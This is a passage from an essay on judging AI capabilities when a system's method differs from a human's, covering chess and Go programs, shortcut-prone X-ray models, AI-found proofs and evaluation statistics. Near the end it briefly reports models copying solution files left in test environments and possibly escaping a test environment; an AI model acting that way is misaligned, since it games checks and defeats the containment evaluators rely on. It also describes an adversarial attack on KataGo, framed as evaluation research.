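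The addition studies contain human assumptions too. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a circle with period 100 partly because we count in tens. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules by looking for patterns a person could identify, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The neurons they couldn't classify showed no clear pattern to the eye but were still among those that mattered most to the answers.

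As a partial remedy, Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers separate finding a mechanism from naming it. Researchers can locate an internal state, change it and measure the effects before they have a word for what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They support this with a proof that the possible properties of an idealised internal state outnumber all finite descriptions. The proof leaves room for such distinctions, but they accept that only experiments can show whether any trained model uses them.

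Researchers can also report how much of the behaviour their explanation does not reproduce. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about three-quarters of the performance it had with the real values. The unexplained quarter might be noise, crude rules or a method nobody has thought of. Until someone finds out which, it is not evidence for or against the model's ability to add.

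## The record of AI systems in games, medicine and mathematics

IBM engineers designed the method Deep Blue used to play chess, so nobody had to reverse-engineer it. The computer searched about 200 million positions a second, skipped lines of play that couldn't affect its choice, and scored the positions it reached with a formula. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. No person plays chess the way Deep Blue did, and many people dismissed the win as brute force. Kasparov later compared its intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

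Calling Deep Blue's method "brute force" doesn't make its chess any weaker. Playing strength is measured by results against opponents, and a move found by checking millions of positions is as hard to answer as the same move found by a grandmaster's intuition. Knowing how the machine worked could still have helped Kasparov, who chose some unusual, quiet openings, hoping for positions in which long-term planning mattered more than calculation. This was a sensible way to look for the method's limits, but he lost the match.

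The dismissal of Deep Blue was right as a comment on general intelligence. The program's search depended on the rules of chess and a scoring formula made for chess, so it couldn't have played draughts or held a conversation. Anyone who knew the method could have predicted this before the match, but many people had assumed that anything able to beat a world champion would have to be clever in other ways too.

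### AlphaGo and a standard for insight

Go has far more possible moves than chess, too many for Deep Blue's kind of search. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate who was winning. It combined them with a Monte Carlo tree search, which tried out many sequences of moves, returned more often to those that had gone well, and chose the move it had explored most. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Go experts called some of its play creative.

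Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists use for animals. When a crow or an ape solves a new problem, psychologists ask whether it had an insight or found the answer by trial and error. Two capacities matter most. Mental scenario building means trying out actions in the mind before taking them. Domain-general understanding lets an animal apply what it has learned about the world to a different kind of problem. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of scenario building, but that AlphaGo lacks domain-general understanding because its model of the world covers only Go.

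Halina's verdict avoids both errors. She credits AlphaGo with a capacity that it has in an unusual form, and she denies it a breadth of ability that one could test for. The first half of the standard may be rather easy to meet, though. Deep Blue also tried out moves internally before making one, so it seems to have built scenarios too, on an enormous scale and with little selectivity.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

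KataGo, a freely available successor to AlphaGo, plays the board game Go better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The attacking program doesn't play Go well, but it lures KataGo into building a group of stones that forms a ring, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. The same attack also won games against other superhuman programs without further training. People can learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

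KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers trained against the improved versions. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developer added examples of that attack to the training, but a further attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was using 65,536 search steps for each move, sixteen times as many as in the December test. It still won by using a ring, but a longer and larger one. Another attacker exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to make a "gift" of two stones.

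These later win rates are well below 97%, so the extra training helped. But it seems to have taught KataGo only about the rings included in that training, and not whatever human players know about rings in general.

"Superhuman at Go" can mean that a program beats the best players when they play the way Go players normally do, and the attacks don't disprove that claim. It can also mean that no person can beat the program, which is false of the versions of KataGo that Pelrine's method defeats. People also tend to infer that such a program judges every position at least as well as a professional. That is false too, since a competent human player can see that the ring is in danger.

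The attackers could train against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. Nobody could play Lee Sedol millions of times while he forgot each game, and he might have blind spots that only such an opponent would find. But a professional who lost one game to the ring would probably not fall for a slightly longer ring the next week.

Wang and colleagues found the ring by testing the program against a kind of opponent it had never met, a test that a cautious evaluator would have recommended whatever the program's mechanism. Distrusting Go programs for being alien gave no reason to suspect the ring or any other particular position, so the attacks don't vindicate that distrust.

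### Chest X-rays and the wrong cues

KataGo's weakness matters only when an opponent looks for it, but a similar weakness in a medical system can appear as soon as the system is used outside the hospital where it was developed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) and found that the systems relied on image features unrelated to the disease. They looked accurate on images from the original sources but failed on images from new hospitals.

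The way researchers had assembled the training data encouraged this. Suppose all the X-rays of COVID patients come from hospital A, and all the others come from hospital B, where technicians mark the films in a different style of lettering. A model that learns to recognise the lettering will get every answer right without using any information about the lungs. At hospital C, where all the films carry the same lettering, it will give sick and healthy patients the same answer. DeGrave and colleagues call the real arrangement nearly ideal for learning shortcuts, and warn that researchers have collected data for other diseases and kinds of scan in the same way.

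A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, offers a way to find such cues before anyone relies on a model. Its "detectives" are small models that each respond to one suspected cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID images in a collection from the rest, that cue is a shortcut in that collection. The researchers measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen COVID image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-COVID image, so 0.5 means the cue is useless. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither was in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

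This is a legitimate objection from mechanism, like the one that discredited the apparent arithmetic of the horse Clever Hans. COVID doesn't make an X-ray sharper, so a link between the two in one collection gives no reason to expect the same link in another. The objection doesn't depend on whether radiologists use sharpness themselves. If a model found a real sign of the disease that no radiologist had noticed, a hospital would be foolish to reject it because radiologists don't use it.

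DeGrave and colleagues add that good results at outside hospitals aren't enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease, because the same shortcut can work at many hospitals. If many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that recognises portable machines may do fairly well at all of them. It would misjudge a patient who was very ill but could still stand up, and a hospital might not notice this from the average score. Studying the model's internal workings can reveal this danger even when its test results are good.

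### A counterexample that anyone can check

A doctor can't tell from a "positive" result whether a model relied on the lungs or the lettering in the image. A mathematical proof, by contrast, contains the reasons for believing its conclusion. If every step is valid, the theorem is true, whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a random process.

In 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that mathematics had not yet had its Deep Blue moment, when a computer produces a proof that no human could. It has since had several. The first came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which he posed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas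 from a distant branch of mathematics, and people soon improved on its result.

The Jacobian conjecture fell in July. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. Suppose a calculation on the map's derivatives, called the Jacobian determinant, gives a constant other than zero. This guarantees that the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture said that such a map never sends *any* two points to the same place, so that one can always run it backwards. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in a very casual social media post, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes as its title. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. With *u* short for 1 + *xy*, the map is

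F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check by hand that the two points have the same output. At the second point, for example, the last entry of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the whole example with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

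In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calls the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", that is, by a computer simply trying maps until one worked. He explains that the determinant of a map of this degree could have terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients all have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, which gives only 360 to adjust across the map's three polynomials.

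Mathematicians then found a reason why the counterexample works, which Tao explains in simple terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The three pairs are far apart, so a small change to one can't turn it into another. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to a suitable three-dimensional slice. So people could understand the result afterwards, whatever went on inside Fable.

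### "A brute-force guessing machine"

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which they say is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

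Emerald Book's *The 91% Failure Rate* (2026) soon dismissed the system much as Deep Blue had been dismissed, calling it "a brute-force guessing machine, not a reasoning intellect". The 91% is presumably the share of the 4,000 problems on which the model made no progress. But a failure rate is weak evidence about method. Most mathematicians would fail on far more than 91% of a list of famous open problems, and nobody would conclude from this that they solved the others by guessing.

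The evidence is also against a more careful version of the charge, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a program can generate candidates and test them. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. One of the others is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, reports that Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November.

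Another reason given for denying models credit is that they only recombine what people have already written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The model had learned the trick from people, but Sauer still calls the solutions "deeply creative". He begins his response by recalling the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. If it is good mathematics for Sauer to reuse a technique in an unexpected place, it is also good mathematics for a model to do so.

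Human understanding is still useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. A proof can be valid even if nobody has understood it, but mathematicians then get only part of what they want from it.

### Successes without a denominator

Most of these successes come from the companies that built the models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described an earlier set as "a selection", and Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Tao made the same complaint about the field in a 2026 lecture, saying that "successes are announced and failures are not." The October release was better because it at least included a total.

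Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoided this selection effect by choosing the problems before testing the models. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a good journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with no human help and a budget of $300. Solutions had to be formal proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

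After GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, the researchers ran it again on the same problems, sometimes with larger budgets. It solved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four. If the model had succeeded by luck, with a 3% chance on each attempt, five more successes in a row on the first conjecture would happen about once in 40 million tries. The six solutions also used three distinct arguments, so the model wasn't repeating a single lucky find. Over all the attempts it solved five conjectures, and it failed at least twice on each of 56 others. These results suggest that the model's ability was reliable but covered only a small part of the list.

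Problems that people have solved but not published provide a different control, because the evaluators know that each one has a solution of reasonable length. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in one such test, First Proof, had solved six or seven of the ten problems. Both tests predate the October and November results, so they are more useful as examples of how to measure this ability than as evidence of its current extent.

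Selection also affects the cases from games and medicine. Deep Blue is famous because it won, and the X-ray models because they failed embarrassingly. Nobody has a list of all the systems that work in non-human ways, so we can't use the record to estimate how often such systems disappoint. But it can still disprove general claims. Deep Blue's win disproves the claim that an inhuman method can't beat the best human, and KataGo is a counterexample to the claim that a program with superhuman results never makes mistakes an amateur could exploit.

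### From proving theorems to judging research

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. People admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering what to prove along the way "is often much more difficult" than proving it. A model that writes a 199-page proof must have some of this skill, because it has to choose the intermediate steps. But it can discover that a step was a bad choice when the argument fails, while a researcher who picks a bad topic may not find out for years.

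*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It used 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5, which had found the Jacobian counterexample a few weeks earlier, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced humans. Random guessing would do as well as Fable about one time in 25, so the result is only weak evidence that Fable has any skill at the task.

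Fable's success in mathematics therefore did not show that it had good research judgement, even though the two often go together in people. Nor does the 60% prove bad judgement, because the right answers in *TASTE* are the preferences of human researchers, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were worth doing. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them. One reader of the *TASTE* forum post doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

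*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly answers this objection. It gave language models the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with the papers people in the area published in 2026. The models fell well short. They were fairly good at finding the directions the community was working on, but worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach.

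Experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, because marking a proposal down for having no human counterpart would be anthropocentric, and the unusual proposals might have been opportunities that everyone else had missed. The experts rated the AI proposals almost as highly as the papers for presentation but much lower for their chance of success, and the proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest. These ratings are still human forecasts, so finding out whether the reviewers overlooked something good would require carrying out a random sample of the proposals they rejected.

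## How to tell whether a difference in mechanism matters

A difference in mechanism counts against a capability only if it makes the system fail at tasks the capability is supposed to cover. An evaluator can check this in four steps:

1. Name the capability and the range of tasks it covers.
2. Name the difference between the system's method and the human one.
3. Work out which tasks within that range the system should get wrong because of the difference.
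4. Test the system on those tasks, and on similar tasks that it should get right.

Suppose a firm wants a model to add pairs of invoice amounts of up to six digits. A critic says that the model splits each number at the comma, adds the pieces separately, and may not carry from one piece to the next. If so, it should make more mistakes on sums like 4,836 + 2,759 than on sums like 4,236 + 2,359. Both sums carry from the units to the tens, but only the first carries across the comma. The firm can test the model on a few hundred sums of each kind. If the model does worse when a carry crosses the comma, the critic was right, and the firm knows which invoices to check. If it does equally well on both, the objection fails for amounts of this size, though it might still hold for longer numbers.

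Many disputes go wrong at the start because nobody has named a task. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) discusses the AI policy of the academic publisher Sage, which describes language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin asks which creative or critical tasks this covers and how reliably a given system does them. He also recommends naming the whole system, including its tools and settings. For example, Sage warns that a model may lack information about events after a certain year, but a product that combines the model with a search engine may be up to date.

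*New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate for the larger population is less certain because it also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the test's questions but not across the larger population.

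Human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to which questions a model can answer. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST notes that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model that can answer a graduate-level question can also answer an undergraduate one, as we usually do with people.

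### Which differences count

| Difference | Does it count against the capability? | Reason | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Yes, if the claim covers questions outside the store | The system has no way to answer a new question | A table of memorised sums |
| Reliance on a cue | Yes, if the cue is absent or misleading elsewhere in the range | The cue and the right answer can come apart | X-ray models that used image features unrelated to COVID-19 |
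| A method that breaks within the claimed range | Yes | The claim is false for those tasks | KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, if the claim is that no person can beat it |
| Different material | Not by itself | The same algorithm can run on different materials | A child and a cash register that both add by carrying |
| A different training goal | Not by itself | A system may learn many things in pursuit of one goal | Othello-GPT, which learned to represent the board by predicting moves |
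| More computation or memory | Not by itself | It affects cost and speed, not whether the answer is right | Deep Blue's search of 200 million positions a second |
| An unfamiliar algorithm that generalises | No | It works across the range | The small network that adds by rotation |
| A mixture of heuristics | It depends on the gaps | Many narrow rules may or may not cover the range | The "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic |
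| Help from tools | It depends on whether the tools will be available | The capability belongs to the model and tools together | GPT-4 solving letter puzzles with code |

Stored answers are a serious worry for particular tests, but they are not a plausible general explanation of how language models work. Gilestro points out that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text took up perhaps 4,000 to 15,000 gigabytes. The model is therefore about 30 to 100 times too small to hold all of that text, though it could easily hold the few hundred questions in a well-known test.

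One way to guard against stored answers is to keep the test questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. Even with secret questions, a model can still rely on misleading cues, such as lettering that shows which hospital an X-ray came from.

Gilestro uses a thought experiment to show how much weight people put on the training goal. Suppose we recovered one of today's language models from an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal states but no record of how it was made. He suspects that many readers would give it more credit than they give the actual model. He accepts that a system's history is evidence about what it can do, but the history matters less as evaluators test the system and study its internal states.

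More computation can make a general method possible. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer immediately, and that each extra step they write out expands what they can compute. A model that needs a thousand words of working to solve a problem can still solve it, though it may be too slow or expensive for some uses.

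### Mixtures of heuristics, and tools

A mixture of heuristics is hard to judge because it may succeed on almost every case without any single principle that guarantees success. Whether this matters depends on how often the heuristics fail, on which cases, and whether anyone will look for those cases. Suppose they fail on 1% of cases. An evaluator who tests a random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and with 300 cases the chance falls to about 5%. The larger sample is therefore a fairly good check for a firm whose future cases will resemble it, but a poor one for a Go program or a spam filter, because an opponent who finds the failing 1% can present only those cases.

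Knowing that a system uses a mixture of rules is a reason to test it on a larger sample of cases and search deliberately for gaps, but not to assume that the gaps are large. We judge an experienced nurse's rules of thumb by how often and how badly they fail, and we can judge the system's rules the same way.

When a model uses tools, it is harder to say which system has the capability. Gilestro lists five things that people call "LLMs": the model after its first stage of training, the model tuned for chat, a system that adds tools, a system in which a person works with the model, and a finished product that may combine several of these. He makes his strongest claims about the last three. A critic who tests a model without tools and an enthusiast who uses a finished product can therefore both be right.

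If the tools will be available whenever the system is used, the evaluator should include them in the test. To find out how much the model contributes, the evaluator can give the same tools to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does just as well, the tools account for most of the performance. The same check applies when the help comes from a person, as it did for Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's unintentional cues.

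### A worked example with probabilities

An evaluator often has several pieces of evidence that point in different directions. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. Suppose we have two hypotheses about a system that has done well so far: its success generalises across the claimed range, or its success rests on a shortcut. For each new piece of evidence,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | generalises) / P(evidence | shortcut).

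The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any real system. They start from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if success generalises | Probability if it rests on a shortcut | New odds | Probability that success generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| It passes an ordinary test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 to 1 | 0.54 |
| It passes an altered test | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10.7 to 1 | 0.91 |
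| Its method is non-human | Equal | Equal | 10.7 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Researchers find stored answers | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 1 | 0.26 |

Passing the ordinary test barely changes the odds because a system that uses a shortcut would probably pass it too. Passing the altered test changes them a lot because such a system would usually fail it. Learning that the method is non-human doesn't change the odds, since we assumed a non-human method was equally likely with or without a shortcut. The stored answers are also a fact about mechanism, but finding them outweighs both passes because they are thirty times as likely if the system uses a shortcut.

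That last step assumes strong evidence, such as the system's accuracy collapsing when researchers disable the stored answers. Finding only that the system has memorised some of the questions is much weaker evidence, because a system can also have a general method, as the small network that adds by rotation did while it still held memorised sums. If 40% of systems that generalise and 60% of those that don't had memorised some questions, this finding would lower the probability that the system generalises only from 0.91 to 0.88.

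Multiplying the ratios like this also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, so that once we know whether the success generalises, learning one result doesn't change the probability of another. This is often false. If the evaluator wrote the altered questions last week and kept them secret, a shortcut system must have passed by some means other than reciting answers to them, so researchers would be less likely to find that it relies on stored answers. Lowering the probability of that finding from 0.60 to 0.10 raises the final figure from 0.26 to 0.68. If the altered test had been online for years, stored answers would be the obvious way for a shortcut system to pass. Raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.90 gives a final figure of 0.19.

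Two altered tests would multiply the odds by 81 if they were independent, but a shortcut that works on one will probably work on another of the same design. A second test adds much more evidence if it targets a different shortcut.

A mechanistic chauvinist might object to the row in which the non-human method makes no difference, since non-human methods may tend to be fragile. Suppose they were twice as common among systems that rely on shortcuts as among systems that generalise. Learning that a system's method was non-human would halve the odds that it generalises. Before any tests, the probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, which is a good reason for caution. After the two passes, it would fall only from 0.91 to 0.84. Non-human methods would have to be more than ten times as common among the shortcut systems to bring the probability back down to 0.50.

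In practice the ratio must be much smaller, because almost every AI system uses a method that differs from ours. If 95% of the systems that generalise use non-human methods, the figure for the others can't exceed 100%, so the finding hardly distinguishes the two groups. A chauvinist who thinks that AI successes usually turn out to be shortcuts should include that belief in the starting odds. Someone who starts at 1 to 4 against the system would reach a probability of 0.73 after the two passes, but can't then lower it again on learning that the system is an AI.

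Gilestro uses Bayes' rule to criticise people who say that a system lacks some hidden essence of intelligence. If the essence makes no difference to what the system does or to what researchers find inside it, any result is as likely with it as without it. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so no evidence can change the probability that the system has it. He contrasts this essence with electrons and genes, which nobody can see directly but which affect what we observe.

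### Questions for sceptics and enthusiasts

Gilestro proposes seven questions to identify scepticism that no evidence could change. He thinks a bad answer to any one of these three is enough:

- What evidence would change your mind?
- Are you saying that the system lacks a quality nobody can observe?
- Does your conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does?

He treats bad answers to another four as a problem only if they form a pattern, since each may be reasonable in a single case:

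- Would you hold people to this standard?
- Did you change your criteria after a system met them?
- Are you objecting to how the system does the task, and not to what it does?
- Do you count the system's training against it, though you wouldn't count a person's education against them?

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. Printers there refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Eighteen prominent men questioned her before vouching that she had. Thomas Jefferson later accepted that the poems existed but wrote that religion "could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything at stake in debates about AI.

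Gilestro's question about what the system is needs care, because a conclusion drawn from the answer is sound if the system really is just a table of stored sums. The question about how a system does the task has a similar weakness, because it covers both the sound objection to the X-ray models and the prejudice Gilestro wants to expose. We can tell these two apart by asking which tasks the system should get wrong.

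Gilestro requires sceptics to answer the first question in advance. For example, a sceptic might agree that a model can review contracts if it finds as many planted errors in 200 new contracts as junior lawyers do. The sceptic then has to accept the result without adding new conditions.

People who credit a model with a capability should make the same commitment. Gilestro comes close to asking for this when he suggests that we ask which failures would justify withdrawing credit from today's models. An enthusiast for the contract model might agree in advance to withdraw the claim if the miss rate exceeds a set figure, or if rewording a clause changes the verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, recommends a formal version of this, called preregistration, in its guide for independent evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026).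 Evaluators agree on their experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

Enthusiasts can also avoid unfavorable results, for example by trying many prompts and reporting only the one that worked. The guide advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

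Another mistake is to blame every failure on an auxiliary factor. Such explanations are sometimes right. Millière and Rathkopf note that an animal may recognise itself in a mirror but leave a mark on its body alone because it doesn't care about the mark. But someone who offers this explanation should be able to suggest a mark the animal would care about, and predict that the animal will try to remove it. If it doesn't, they should give up the explanation. Similarly, someone who blames a model's mistakes on a confusing format should predict how much the model will improve with a clearer one.

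### How the purpose changes the evidence needed

The International Network's guide advises evaluators to first decide why they are testing a model, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows". It suggests average accuracy for judging typical performance and worst-case figures for judging risk. These two purposes can require very different evidence about the same model.

A model that succeeds at a harmful task on only 5% of attempts can still be dangerous. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Similarly, a model that does a useful task correctly 95% of the time can be too unreliable to work unsupervised, because it has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 such tasks.

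OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra is an example of evidence of a hazard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in August 2026 the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a category in its rules for dangerous capabilities. After more tests, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet this level. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against harmful use.

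This description of the Critical level includes tools but doesn't require any particular method. A flaw that a model finds by crude trial and error is as useful to an attacker as one it finds by careful reasoning. A model that recites a memorised recipe for a poison can be dangerous even if it knows no chemistry, because the recipe still works.

Dismissing a capability because of its mechanism can be a safety mistake. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* said that the limitations of the company's models had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Anyone who relies on a model's limitations in this way needs evidence that the model can't do the harmful task, and saying that it only matches patterns doesn't provide that evidence.

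Mechanism can still matter in a hazard assessment, because a model may pass a test with help that an attacker wouldn't have. The International Network's guide warns that models sometimes find solution files left in the test environment. A model that copies such a file hasn't shown that it can break into a real system. But if it escapes from the test environment to look for the answers, it has shown a different dangerous capability, whatever its score. A fair test gives the model the kind of help a real attacker could provide. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice similarly requires AI companies to try to bring out a model's abilities in ways that match both what people who misuse it could do and how the companies expect the model to be used.

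Using a model unsupervised requires more evidence about how far its success will extend. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as a goal for evaluation, and argued for measuring reliability as well. NIST's analysis shows how an average can hide differences in reliability. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments were valid. On the tables, their answers were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A firm could learn which tables cause trouble and give those to a person. It is harder to plan around a model that may label the same argument valid one day and invalid the next.

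In its draft guidance on automated tests, NIST acknowledges that they can't meet every goal of an evaluation. For example, a firm can't test a model on clauses that lawyers haven't invented yet. But if the firm learns that the model relies on certain stock phrases, it can expect trouble when those phrases go out of use. It can then have a lawyer read the new contracts until it has tested the model on them.
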